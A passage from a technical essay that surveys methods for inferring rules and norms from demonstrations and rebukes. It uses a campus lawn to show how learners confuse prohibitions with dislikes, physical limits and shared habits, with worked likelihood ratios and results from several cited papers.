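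The choice of comparison also affects which rules a learner finds on the campus. The table shows how many walks each rule would exclude if people picked routes at random, and how many it would exclude if they were noisily rational and trying to save time.

| Candidate rule | Random walkers | Walkers trying to save time |
|---|---|---|
| Never cross the lawn | 33% | 72% |
| Never take the road | 33% | 1% |
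| Always take the gravel | 67% | 73% |

Someone who picks a route at random is as likely to take a slow one as a quick one. Avoiding the road therefore looks as significant as avoiding the lawn, though nobody in a hurry would take the road anyway. Suppose the only rule is a ban on crossing the lawn, and 19 of 20 walkers take the gravel while one takes the road. If we treat each walk as a single step, the violation cost of `always gravel` averages 0.05 for the walkers and 0.67 for random behavior, a difference of 0.62. For `always (not grass)`, the difference is only 0.33. The false obligation fits better and is one symbol shorter, so the learner would discard the true ban and count the legal walk on the road as a minor violation.

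Scobee and Sastry's method can rule out a ban on the road from the same walker alone, and it infers only a ban on the lawn. Comparing demonstrations with random behavior is still useful to an engineer who doesn't know what the demonstrators wanted and just needs a readable summary of what they did. But people with goals rarely behave at random, so the summary will include their goals and habits along with any rules.

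### Prohibited, impossible or dangerous

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviors that are "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system even though the nominal model allows them. In their example, a general model of cars includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². One particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Both restrictions remove trajectories from the model in the same way, so the likelihood can't distinguish the legal limit from the physical one.

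The difference between a forbidden action and one that merely isn't worth doing matters when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. A car with a stronger engine may accelerate at 5 m/s² without breaking any rule, but it must still obey the speed limit. Learned constraints can also include dangers. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon in which a lion occupies the shorter of two bridges. An expert takes the longer one, and the learner concludes that there is some unknown reason to avoid the shorter one. Avoiding it may save the learner's life, but crossing it isn't forbidden.

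Engineers can often separate the impossible from the forbidden by adding physical limits to the nominal model. Chou and colleagues' method considers only alternatives that the demonstrator could physically have carried out, so its inferred constraints can't include the limits of a known engine. Similarly, if a camera shows a fence around the lawn, engineers can add the fence to the model. The separation is harder when the engineer doesn't know about a physical limit, such as the obstacle that the 16 volunteers walked around.

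Even a constraint that comes from a real rule can depend on the demonstrator's physical abilities. Suppose cyclists must keep off the lawn and need 3 meters to stop from full speed. A cyclist heading for the grass at full speed from 2 meters away will end up on it whatever she does. Obedient cyclists never get into this situation, so a learner will classify it as forbidden, although the rule covers only the grass.

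In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens in general. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable, including the violations themselves. An expert who avoids only the violations behaves the same as one who avoids the whole tube, so no demonstration can distinguish them. If the learning algorithm is ideal and the expert eventually visits every state outside the tube, the learned constraint is exactly the tube.

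They tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. One had about twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The constraint learned from around 200 demonstrations per car was larger for the car with less control, roughly matching the tubes they had calculated. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm extends its constraints in a similar way by design. If a state leaves no allowed action, the algorithm also forbids the actions that are certain to lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes.

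The larger constraint suits the cyclists. But a delivery robot following it would keep its distance from the lawn even if it could stop instantly, though nobody has forbidden it to go near. A loaded cart, which needs more room to stop than a bicycle, would also be too cautious, because it would add its own stopping distance to the cyclists' instead of measuring from the grass. Constraints learned from agile demonstrators transfer better, since someone who can stop at once has no reason to avoid anything but the grass. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several kinds of demonstrator and keeping only what the constraints have in common, which on the campus would be the states that pedestrians, cyclists and carts all avoid.

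### Whose reward?

The result of any method based on forgone gains depends on the reward the engineer supplies. Suppose two engineers analyze the same 20 walks on the gravel. One assumes that walkers care only about time. Forbidding the lawn then improves the fit by 1.28, far above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, and the algorithm infers a ban. The other assumes that walkers also dislike crossing the grass as much as walking 6 extra minutes. Forbidding the lawn now improves the fit by only 0.006, and the algorithm infers no ban. The first engineer's robot will treat the lawn as forbidden even if crossing is permitted, and the second engineer's robot may drive across it when the gravel path closes, even if crossing is forbidden.

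Researchers know about this dependence. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so most methods assume the reward is observable. Chou and colleagues similarly assume a known cost, because if a constraint were just another penalty, we couldn't tell whether the demonstrator made a particular move to avoid the penalty or to reduce the ordinary cost. The assumption is reasonable for a factory robot whose engineers wrote its cost function, but less so for pedestrians, whose preferences nobody has written down.

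Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a neural network's approximation. Violations increased in all five robot tasks, rising from 54 to 134 per thousand steps in the running task with the forbidden area. When the network also had to match how the reward changes with small changes in state and action, violations fell in every task, to 51 in the running task. The network learned from the true reward in both cases, so the experiment shows that the method can tolerate a slightly inaccurate reward, but doesn't address the case where a learner has left out one of the demonstrator's dislikes.

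If the reward leaves out a dislike, the dislike passes the same test as a prohibition. Suppose someone walks around a lawn even though crossing it would earn her more reward. If she always takes the best route, all things considered, then her reason for avoiding the lawn must matter to her at least as much as the reward she gives up, but this doesn't show whether that reason is a rule or just a dislike.

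Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests a partial remedy. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there, instead of guessing it. An engineer could do the same with recordings of the lawn from before a suspected ban. If 72 percent of walkers crossed it in March and nobody has crossed it since April, a long-standing dislike of grass can't explain this, because it would have kept people off in March too. Something must have changed, though it could be a new sprinkler instead of a new rule. The comparison also requires recordings from a time when the rule wasn't in force, and for customs such as queuing there may be none.

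## Forbidden, or merely disliked

A rule applies to a whole group, while dislikes usually differ from person to person, so a learner can look for evidence of a rule without knowing how any particular walker feels about wet grass. If ten people with different tastes all keep off a lawn, a ban explains their agreement more easily than ten separate dislikes. The learner can also watch how others react when somebody crosses the lawn. People who only dislike walking on grass have little reason to object when someone else does it, but people who believe in a rule often object when someone breaks it. A record of one person avoiding the lawn contains neither kind of evidence.

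### Ten people or ten walks

Suppose half of all people dislike crossing the lawn as much as they dislike walking 6 extra minutes, and the other half don't mind crossing it. Walkers are noisily rational, as before. If crossing is permitted, someone who doesn't mind the grass avoids it on a given walk with probability 0.279, and someone who dislikes it avoids it with probability 0.994. For a stranger, the probability is the average of the two, 0.636.

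If ten different people each walk once, the probability that they all avoid the lawn is 0.636¹⁰, or 0.0108. Under a ban that everyone obeys, the probability is 1, which makes the record about 92 times as likely.

If one person walks ten times, her taste is the same every time, so we have to average over the two tastes after multiplying the ten walks together:

½ × 0.279¹⁰ + ½ × 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.47

This record favors a ban by only about 2 to 1. Her ten walks practically rule out the possibility that she is free to cross and doesn't mind the grass, but she may well be one of the people who dislike it. Ten more walks by her raise the ratio only to 2.3, while ten more people raise it to about 8,500. If the camera footage doesn't distinguish one walker from another, we can't know which of these ratios applies.

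The result also depends on how common the dislike is. If nine people in ten disliked the grass, the evidence from ten different people avoiding it would favor a ban by only 2.2 to 1.

### Mud, habit and imitation

The calculation for ten people assumes that their tastes are independent, meaning that knowing one walker's taste doesn't help predict another's. The table shows how the evidence changes when their tastes are not independent.

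| If crossing is permitted and | Ratio for a ban after 10 people | After 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| each walker has an independent taste | 92 | 8,500 |
| there is one chance in ten that the lawn is muddy and everyone dislikes it | 10 | 11 |
| everyone shares the same taste, which is equally likely to be dislike or indifference | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| everyone copies the first walker | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the walkers' tastes are independent when the lawn is dry, but mud gives them all the same reason to avoid it. In the third, perhaps everyone grew up in a town where people keep to paths. Ten such people provide no more evidence than one person walking ten times. In the last row, only the first walker makes a decision, so the other walks add no evidence. A learner that counts people without accounting for what they have in common can therefore become very confident of a rule that doesn't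 exist.

Simulated learners make this mistake. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2024) study agents in a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at the same time and jointly change their surroundings. The agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own reward, which represents its desires, but they all share the same rules. A learner can therefore combine evidence from the rewards that different agents give up.

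The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. It considered 68 possible rules, five of which the agents were following, and accepted a rule once its probability reached 95 percent. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real. That share had been 47 percent a quarter of the way through, so false rules were accumulating faster than real ones. When only one rule was in force, the learner accepted it in 57 percent of runs, and 6 percent of the rules it accepted were real.

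The learner accepted a false rule that forbade agents to move when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Watching more agents wouldn't have helped, because they all lived beside the same clean river. The learner also accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule, because it calculated the probability of each rule as if no other rule existed. When one rule already explained an omission, the learner didn't lower its confidence in the others.

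The learner made the opposite mistake about a duty that was hard to fulfill. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but first had to catch up with them. The learner saw many failed attempts and gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. A better learner would account for people trying to do their duty and failing.

In another experiment, three agents started with no established rules. Each tried following rules that it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence for those rules. The agents eventually agreed on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. These rules don't meet the definition of a norm by Malle and colleagues, which also requires people to demand that others comply. The experiments contained no sanctions, so the agents had no way to do this. The rules could still be called real norms in a looser sense, because every agent believed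 in them and followed them.

### A violation and a rebuke

In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), Tan Zhi-Xuan and Ong studied how people combine the two kinds of evidence. They gave 200 participants in the United States two illustrated stories. In the first, which concerns a possible obligation, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table instead of taking it to the return station. Casey sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, which concerns a possible prohibition, Avery throws crumpled paper onto a street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

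Tan and Ong compared three models of how people think norms and desires cause actions:

- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both influence actions, but norms don't change what people want.
- In the desire mediation model, norms influence actions only by changing what people want.
- In the fully connected model, norms influence actions both directly and by changing what people want.

They also tested a model with desires alone and one with norms alone. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm was, how likely the characters were to want something, and how likely they were to act in various circumstances. The researchers used these estimates as inputs to the models. About 50 other participants per story judged the norm and the desires after learning what the characters had done, and the researchers compared those judgments with the models' predictions. The table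 gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Model | Returning a tray | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely to exist after a violation and more likely again after a rebuke. The lawn example shows the same pattern. Suppose one walker in a hundred ignores a ban. After ten different people avoid the lawn, the evidence favors a ban by 83 to 1. If an eleventh crosses, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1. Suppose also that a crossing brings a rebuke 11 percent of the time if forbidden and 1 percent if permitted. If someone rebukes the eleventh walker, the ratio rises back to about 25 to 1.

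The fully connected model fitted best for littering. The desire mediation model left belief in the norm too high after Avery littered, because in that model Avery's wish to get rid of the paper mainly explains the act. In the fully connected model, littering is also direct evidence that no norm was holding Avery back.

The results for the tray story are less clear. Participants thought a norm would make people more likely to want to return a tray, and more likely to return it even when their desires stayed the same. These estimates contradicted both of the simpler models. Yet both simpler models predicted the final judgments better than the fully connected one did, and the model with desires alone did just as well as the fully connected one. Tan and Ong suggest that participants thought about norms too differently for the averages to identify a single model. Before they saw anyone act, many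 were also already certain that the norm existed, so further evidence could do little to raise their confidence.

Participants also took a rebuke as evidence about the person giving it. When Casey asked for the tray to be returned, they became more confident both that there was a norm and that Casey wanted the tray back. A learner that treats every rebuke as enforcing a rule would miss that it may also reflect what the speaker wants.

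### Finding the act that caused a rebuke

When one park visitor shouts at another, an onlooker knows that the first disapproved of something but may not know what. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that looks for the cause among the events just before a rebuke. In one example, simulated visitors can eat, litter or move around. The observer has seen ten rebukes and remembers the three events before each. Eating and littering both occurred before all ten, and moving occurred before four. If the observer keeps only events that preceded at least half of the rebukes, it drops moving but keeps eating, littering, and the sequences of those two in either order.

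Eating isn't forbidden in this example, but the algorithm can't infer that because it examines only episodes that end in a rebuke. Including other episodes would show that visitors who ate and then used a bin drew no objection. The observer instead asks another agent whether each candidate is really a rule.

The researchers tested this with 100 agents, including 46 who littered and four who punished littering. In one run, every agent had identified the rule after 91 rounds when observers could check a candidate rule only with a punisher, and after 7 when they could ask anyone who had already identified it. The faster method doesn't provide much independent confirmation, since most of those who answered had learned the rule from a punisher or from someone a punisher had convinced.

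An obligation is harder to trace because its violation is something that didn't happen. A customer who leaves a restaurant without tipping has also failed to sing, to praise the cook and to do countless other things. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, therefore compare customers who were rebuked with customers who weren't:

1. Separate the recorded visits that contain a rebuke from those that don't.
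2. Find events that the visits with a rebuke have in common, such as paying and then leaving.
3. Look for longer sequences containing the same events in the visits without a rebuke.
4. Treat whatever the longer sequences add as a possible obligation.

In the example, the observer has seen ten visits, four of them with a rebuke. Two of the other six include both paying and leaving, and in both the customer tipped in between. Tipping after paying is therefore a candidate obligation. The method only works if some people do the act and others don't. If everyone who tips also says thank you, the observer can't tell which of the two the waiter expected.

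The researchers simulated a restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who sometimes rebuked the non-tippers. They varied how many events before a rebuke the observer considered and ran the algorithm 20 times for each setting.

| Events considered before a rebuke | Runs in which tipping was the only candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 85% |

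When it considered only one event, the observer found tipping as one of several candidates in another 65 percent of runs and missed it in the remaining 30 percent. Considering more than five events didn't help, because a customer did at most five things before a rebuke: arrive, order, eat, pay and leave.

Both algorithms also delete a rule when the evidence of sanctions disappears. In one restaurant simulation, the waiters stopped punishing between rounds 300 and 600. By round 500, every agent had dropped the tipping rule, although the simulation still contained 25 customers who tipped. According to the paper on prohibitions, sanctions can disappear either because nobody is left to punish violations or because everyone has accepted the rule and stopped breaking it. An observer that deletes the rule in the second case may have to break it to learn it again.

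### Weighing rebukes and silence

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines evidence from compliance with evidence from violations. For each possible rule, the method calculates the odds that the rule exists compared with there being no rules at all. After every journey by another agent, it updates the odds twice, once for the route and once for any rebukes along the way.

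The method assumes that an agent who obeys the rules chooses at random among the routes that comply with them. If the lawn is forbidden, a walker has two routes left instead of three, so the probability of taking the gravel rises from one third to one half. Each walk on the gravel therefore multiplies the odds of a ban on the lawn by about 1.5. But it raises the odds of a ban on the road by the same factor, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random behavior has the same problem. Cranefield and colleagues note that the method could give easier routes more weight, but their experiments treated all routes as equally attractive, so the method has to rely on rebukes to tell forbidden routes from unpopular ones.

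For those, it uses three probabilities: that someone sees a violation, that someone who sees it rebukes the offender, and that a rebuke occurs for reasons unrelated to any rule. If these are s, r and u, the probability of a rebuke after a violation is

u + (1 − u) × s × r

and the probability of a rebuke when there is no violation is just u. The table applies this to someone who crosses the lawn. The first row uses the values from the experiments, and the other two use values that may be closer to life on a campus.

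| Violations seen | Seen violations rebuked | Rebukes without a rule | If someone rebukes the walker | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 98 to 1 for a ban | 50 to 1 against |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 11 to 1 for a ban | 1.1 to 1 against |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 2.9 to 1 for a ban | 1.1 to 1 against |

In the first row, silence is strong evidence that crossing is permitted, because almost every violation would bring a rebuke. In the second, silence is weak evidence, because most violations draw no rebuke. It would take 44 crossings without a rebuke for the silence alone to favor permission by 100 to 1. The crossings themselves are additional evidence, since fewer people would cross if it were forbidden. If the camera shows that nobody else was near the lawn, the absence of a rebuke is not evidence either way.

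Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map with 35 locations, where travelers had to follow seven rules about which places to visit or avoid. The learner adopted the 18 most probable rules, even if some were unlikely, and used them to plan its own journeys. "Precision" in the table is the share of its planned journeys that complied with the real rules, and "recall" is the share of compliant journeys that its adopted rules allowed. The figures are averages after 20 observed journeys.

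| Method | Travelers ignoring the rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Bayesian | 30% | 67% | 85% |
| Bayesian | 100% | 57% | 74% |
| Learning from sanctions | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| Learning from sanctions | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Plan recognition | 1% or 30% | 0% | 0% |

Savarimuthu and colleagues' sanction method and Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition method both inferred so many false constraints that they rejected most or all of the compliant journeys. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the researchers wrote the real rules in the language it uses. Even so, about a third of the journeys it planned broke a rule, which would be unacceptable for a hospital robot, for example.

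Observers also can't use rebukes to distinguish between rules that forbid exactly the same behavior. Suppose the road is closed and people can take only the lawn or the gravel. Walking on the lawn then violates both a ban on the lawn and a duty to take the gravel, so either rule would lead to the same rebukes. If the road reopens and someone takes it without being rebuked, that is some evidence against the duty.

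### Searching for more complicated rules

The method has to start with a finite list of possible rules, but real rules can have any number of conditions and exceptions. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many obligations and prohibitions, with or without a permission that makes an exception. The grammar also gives each expression a prior probability. The possibility that there is no norm gets half of the total, and simpler conditions generally get more than complicated ones.

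The learner searches this space by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling. It starts with a random expression, replaces a random part with a newly generated one, and calculates how well the result explains the observations. It tends to keep changes that improve the explanation but sometimes accepts worse ones, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm moved five colored blocks among three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. The learner was shown no sanctions. It could detect the permission because the arm sometimes put a square block in zone 3 when the obligation alone would have required zone 2. When the arm ignored the rule in at most a quarter of its runs, the learner gave the true rule, or an equivalent one, the highest probability of the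 expressions it found. At higher rates, it sometimes inferred that there was no rule.

The separate searches didn't converge on the same distribution of rules, so the learner could identify a good candidate but couldn't reliably estimate how probable it was. Cranefield and Dhiman also assumed that the arm was equally likely to use any permitted zone. If the arm had used the nearest zone more often to save energy, the learner could have mistaken that preference for a rule.

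A permission that makes no exception to any rule lengthens the expression without explaining the behavior any better, so the learner prefers the version without it. At the two colleges with a red flag, the learner would therefore find the ban on crossing when the flag is up but leave out South College's express permission to cross when it is down.

Researchers have also tried the Bayesian approach on real events. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, extracted 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments from a year of news reports. They looked for obligations and prohibitions, such as having to respond to one kind of event with another. A model with norms fitted the data significantly better than one that only predicted each event from those before it. But shared interests and diplomatic habits could also produce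 such patterns, so the better fit doesn't show that any government would regard departing from them as a violation.

### Well-kept rules and personal annoyance

Sanctions are most useful for learning rules that people often break. If one walker in a hundred ignores the ban on the lawn and one violation in ten brings a rebuke, the camera will record about one rebuke per thousand walkers. Long before then, a varied crowd keeping off the lawn will be strong evidence of the ban if its members choose independently. Rebukes can help most when people's choices aren't independent, for example when mud gives everyone the same reason to avoid the lawn. Mud doesn't explain why a passerby would tell someone else to get off the grass, so the rebuke is evidence of a ban.

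However, people also complain about things that merely annoy them. Someone may scold a walker for bringing mud into the library, even if no rule forbids crossing the lawn. The Bayesian method allows for such complaints but assumes that they are equally likely after any action. In practice, they are more common after actions that people dislike, which are also the actions a learner is most likely to confuse with forbidden ones. If 5 percent of permitted crossings bring a complaint instead of 1 percent, a rebuke favors a ban by only 2.9 to 1 instead of 11 to 1, as the third row of the table of rebukes shows.

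The park simulation had a similar problem. Its four punishers acted on their personal views about littering, and the algorithm treated those views as the whole society's rule, even though 46 of the 100 agents littered. Four punishers may be too few to make their view a norm, unless the community has given them the authority to make rules.

A learner should therefore track who gives the rebukes as well as who avoids the lawn. Ten complaints may reflect only a love of grass if they all come from one gardener, but they are much harder to explain without a rule if they come from different people, including some who would like to take the shortcut themselves.

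## Absolute rule or heavy cost: varying tasks, stakes and surroundings

Someone who only dislikes wet shoes will cross a lawn if she gains enough by it, while someone who believes that crossing is forbidden has a reason to stay off wherever she is going and however late she is. Both stay off the lawn on an ordinary walk to the library, so an engineer can try to tell them apart by recording people on other errands, in more of a hurry, or when their usual path is closed. Such changes also reveal that people are permitted to do things they previously had no reason to do. For example, people don't take the path to the boathouse when they are walking to the library, but they do when they want a boat.

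### One refusal at high stakes

Suppose a walker has an exam in the library, and each minute matters ten times as much as usual. Taking the lawn instead of the gravel now saves her the equivalent of 10 ordinary minutes. If crossing is permitted and she dislikes the grass as much as 6 ordinary minutes of walking, the lawn scores −20 − 6 = −26, the gravel −30 and the road −60. A noisily rational walker then crosses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98 percent. If the camera shows her on the gravel, that single walk favors a ban by about 56 to 1, compared with 1.006 to 1 for the same walk on an ordinary day.

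| Dislike of the grass, in ordinary minutes | Chance of crossing on an ordinary day | Chance of crossing when minutes matter ten times as much | Ratio for a ban after one high-stakes refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 98% | 56 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 1.00005 |

If crossing would gain a walker G minutes and her dislike of it is equivalent to losing d minutes, one refusal favors a ban over that dislike by about 1 + exp(G − d) to 1. The ratio is at least 20 to 1 for any dislike up to G − 2.9 minutes. When G is 10, that limit is about 7 minutes, and it would take some 1,300 ordinary walks to rule out the same range. But the refusal is almost no evidence against a dislike of 20 minutes. Ruling that out takes a refusal when crossing would gain her 23 minutes, and even that wouldn't rule out a dislike of 40. A large enough dislike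 can explain a refusal at any stakes, so the test only sets a lower bound on how much she dislikes crossing.

A robot sometimes needs only a lower bound on the penalty. If a delivery robot would never save more than 4 minutes by crossing the lawn, it should stay off whether the penalty is 7 minutes or infinite.

Closing the gravel path has a similar effect to raising the stakes, because crossing the lawn then saves 4 minutes instead of 1. If 20 walkers take the road while the gravel is closed, their choices favor a ban over a 6-minute dislike by 13 to 1. With the gravel open, 20 walks that avoided the lawn favored a ban by only 1.14 to 1.

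These figures hold only if the dislike stays the same when the stakes rise. A walker on her way to a job interview may be in a great hurry and also care ten times as much as usual about her shoes. Her dislike is then worth 60 minutes, and she will take the gravel even if the lawn is open to everyone.

Some researchers deliberately represent rules as finite penalties. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives each constraint a penalty, set at 50 points in its experiments. On the campus, a walker with a 50-minute penalty for crossing would usually cross once it saved her more than 50 minutes. Her strong dislike of crossing would look like an absolute prohibition to someone who tested her with a saving of 30 minutes, but not to someone who tested her with 60.

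### Searching for the price

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the stakes test into a systematic search. They divide a person's reward into a known part, which depends on the task, and a hidden part that she brings to every task, such as her concern for her health or for the law. The learner sets up a task where the person can, from any starting place, stay put or move to a reference place with zero reward. If she stays, the hidden reward and the task reward at her starting place must add up to at least zero. The learner then changes the task reward and repeats the test, each time halving the range of possible values for the hidden reward. Since one task tests every place at once, a few tasks are enough even on a large map.

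Suppose a learner assumes that a walker's dislike of the lawn is equivalent to losing between 0 and 64 minutes, and it varies how many minutes she gains by crossing. If her dislike is equivalent to 6 minutes and she always takes the best option, she crosses for 32, 16 and 8 minutes but refuses for 4. The learner then knows that the value is between 4 and 8. A walker who would never break a ban refuses for 32, 48, 56 and 60 minutes, so the learner's estimate approaches 64, the largest value it considered. The proof by Amin and colleagues needs such a limit, and they assume that the hidden reward of each place lies between −1 and 1. An engineer could raise the limit and repeat the search. If the estimate rises with the limit every time, no gain within the range tested is enough to make the walker cross.

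Most learners can't choose their tasks. For tasks that arrive in any order, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that acts on its best guess and receives a demonstration only when its policy is noticeably worse than the person's. The number of such mistakes has an upper limit, even though the learner may never learn the hidden reward. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning why people avoid the grass.

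### Rules with emergency exceptions

High stakes can also make a rule look like a dislike. Suppose the college forbids crossing the lawn except in an emergency. Nobody crosses on ordinary days, but one day somebody runs across with a defibrillator. A learner that considers only an absolute ban and a dislike has to conclude that people dislike crossing the lawn, since the ban can't explain what happened. It may then cross the lawn itself whenever a parcel is urgent enough.

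People sometimes break even rules that have no exceptions. Suppose one walker in five ignores the ban when minutes matter ten times as much. If a student who is late for an exam crosses, the crossing then favors a 6-minute dislike over a ban by only about 5 to 1.

It therefore helps to vary people's reasons for crossing as well as how much they gain. If only wet shoes keep them off the grass, they should cross for anything that matters more to them than dry shoes. A rule with an emergency exception allows crossing only for certain reasons. If people cross to bring ice for a sprained ankle but keep off when they are about to miss an exam, even though the exam matters more to them, a constant dislike of wet shoes can't explain both choices.

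### Several tasks, one constraint

Kim and colleagues use the variety in people's tasks to learn constraints. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They turn the usual alternation between planning and adding constraints into a game between two algorithms. One plans a policy under the current constraint, and the other then picks the constraint that the policies found so far violate most relative to the expert. After enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does.

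With demonstrations of only one task, the learned constraint can be far too strict. Engineers commonly add some randomness to the policy player's choices, so it occasionally visits every place it can reach. The constraint player can then distinguish the policy player from the expert by forbidding every place the expert didn't visit. If the recordings show only people walking to the library, the learner may forbid the road and the boathouse path along with the lawn.

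In the multi-task version, each task has its own policy player, but every expert must satisfy the same constraint. Once the recordings include people walking to the boathouse and to a bus stop on the road, the constraint can no longer forbid either route. It can still forbid the lawn, which nobody used even though it would have shortened some of these walks.

A dislike that everyone shares would have the same effect, because wet shoes are as unpleasant on the way to the bus as on the way to the library. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes a method that learns both the shared constraints and the individual preferences of experts who have different goals. This should help distinguish one person's dislike of grass from a constraint, but a dislike common to all the experts could still be mistaken for one.

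The method also assumes that the same rules apply to every task. Suppose only porters with heavy trolleys may cross the lawn. If the learner's constraints refer only to places, a single recording of a porter crossing rules out any constraint that forbids the lawn, so the learner will let everyone cross.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly, apart from its scale. There must be as many different expert policies as state-action pairs, so a map with 100 places and 4 possible moves from each would require 400 policies. No expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. Each expert must earn the highest reward that the constraint allows, and must be able to earn more without the constraint. People who have no use for the lawn don't meet this last condition, however many of them the camera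 records.

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious and offer a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, a constraint learned from enough demonstrated tasks keeps the learner nearly as safe as the experts on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, a serious violation is still possible in a rare task, such as a delivery to the middle of the lawn.

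In the main multi-task experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze. It could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered roughly the whole maze, even though ten tasks are far fewer than the exact conditions require. The demonstrators were software agents that had access to the true constraint and had no preferences of their own, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can tell a rule from a shared dislike.

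Adding tasks takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to train a policy for each one. Qadri and colleagues used the same method and stopped at about 200 tasks for this reason. They attribute the remaining errors in their learned constraints to places the experts seldom visited. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also uses the method to learn functions that keep a robot's controller out of unsafe states.

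Constraints learned from too little variety can keep a robot safe but make it perform poorly. Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints from one simulated robot to two others, one with a different body and goal and one with two disabled legs. With constraints from two comparison methods, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained to ignore the constraints, probably because the transferred constraints were too strict.

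### Limits that resemble prices

Some rules limit how often people do something instead of forbidding it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a noisily rational person who obeys such a limit behaves exactly like someone with no limit and a different reward. But the reward that matches her behavior in one setting may not match it in another.

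Suppose walkers don't mind the grass, but the college allows at most 1 percent of walks to cross it. While the gravel is open, obedient walkers behave as if crossing the grass were as bad as 5.5 extra minutes of walking. If the gravel closes, a dislike of that size would lead them to cross on 18 percent of walks. The limit still holds them to 1 percent, so they now behave as if crossing were as bad as 8.6 extra minutes. A robot that had stored the rule as a 5.5-minute penalty would cross 18 times as often as the college allows once the gravel closed.

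An engineer can recognize a limit by comparing how often people do something when they gain more or less by it. People who dislike it do it more often when they gain more, whereas people who have reached a limit do it equally often, so their apparent dislike changes with the gain. Lindner and colleagues prove that one shared penalty may be unable to explain two experts who obey the same constraint. Suppose a student saves 1 minute by crossing, a courier saves 5, and each may cross on one walk in ten. If both always take the best option, a penalty of 1 minute would leave the student with no preference between the routes, but the courier would cross every time. A penalty of 5 minutes would stop the student from crossing. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the penalty separately for each task.

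The test can't distinguish an absolute ban from a penalty of more than 5 minutes, because either one keeps both the student and the courier on the gravel.

### Rewards that carry over to new places

Changing the surroundings can also resolve some of the uncertainty about a learned reward. For example, potential shaping can deduct 5 points for stepping from the gate onto the grass and return them for stepping off, without changing how people walk. If the gardener then lays planks over the grass, the same step from the gate leads onto planks. A walker with the shaped reward still loses 5 points for that step but never gets them back, so she should avoid it more than a walker with the unshaped reward.

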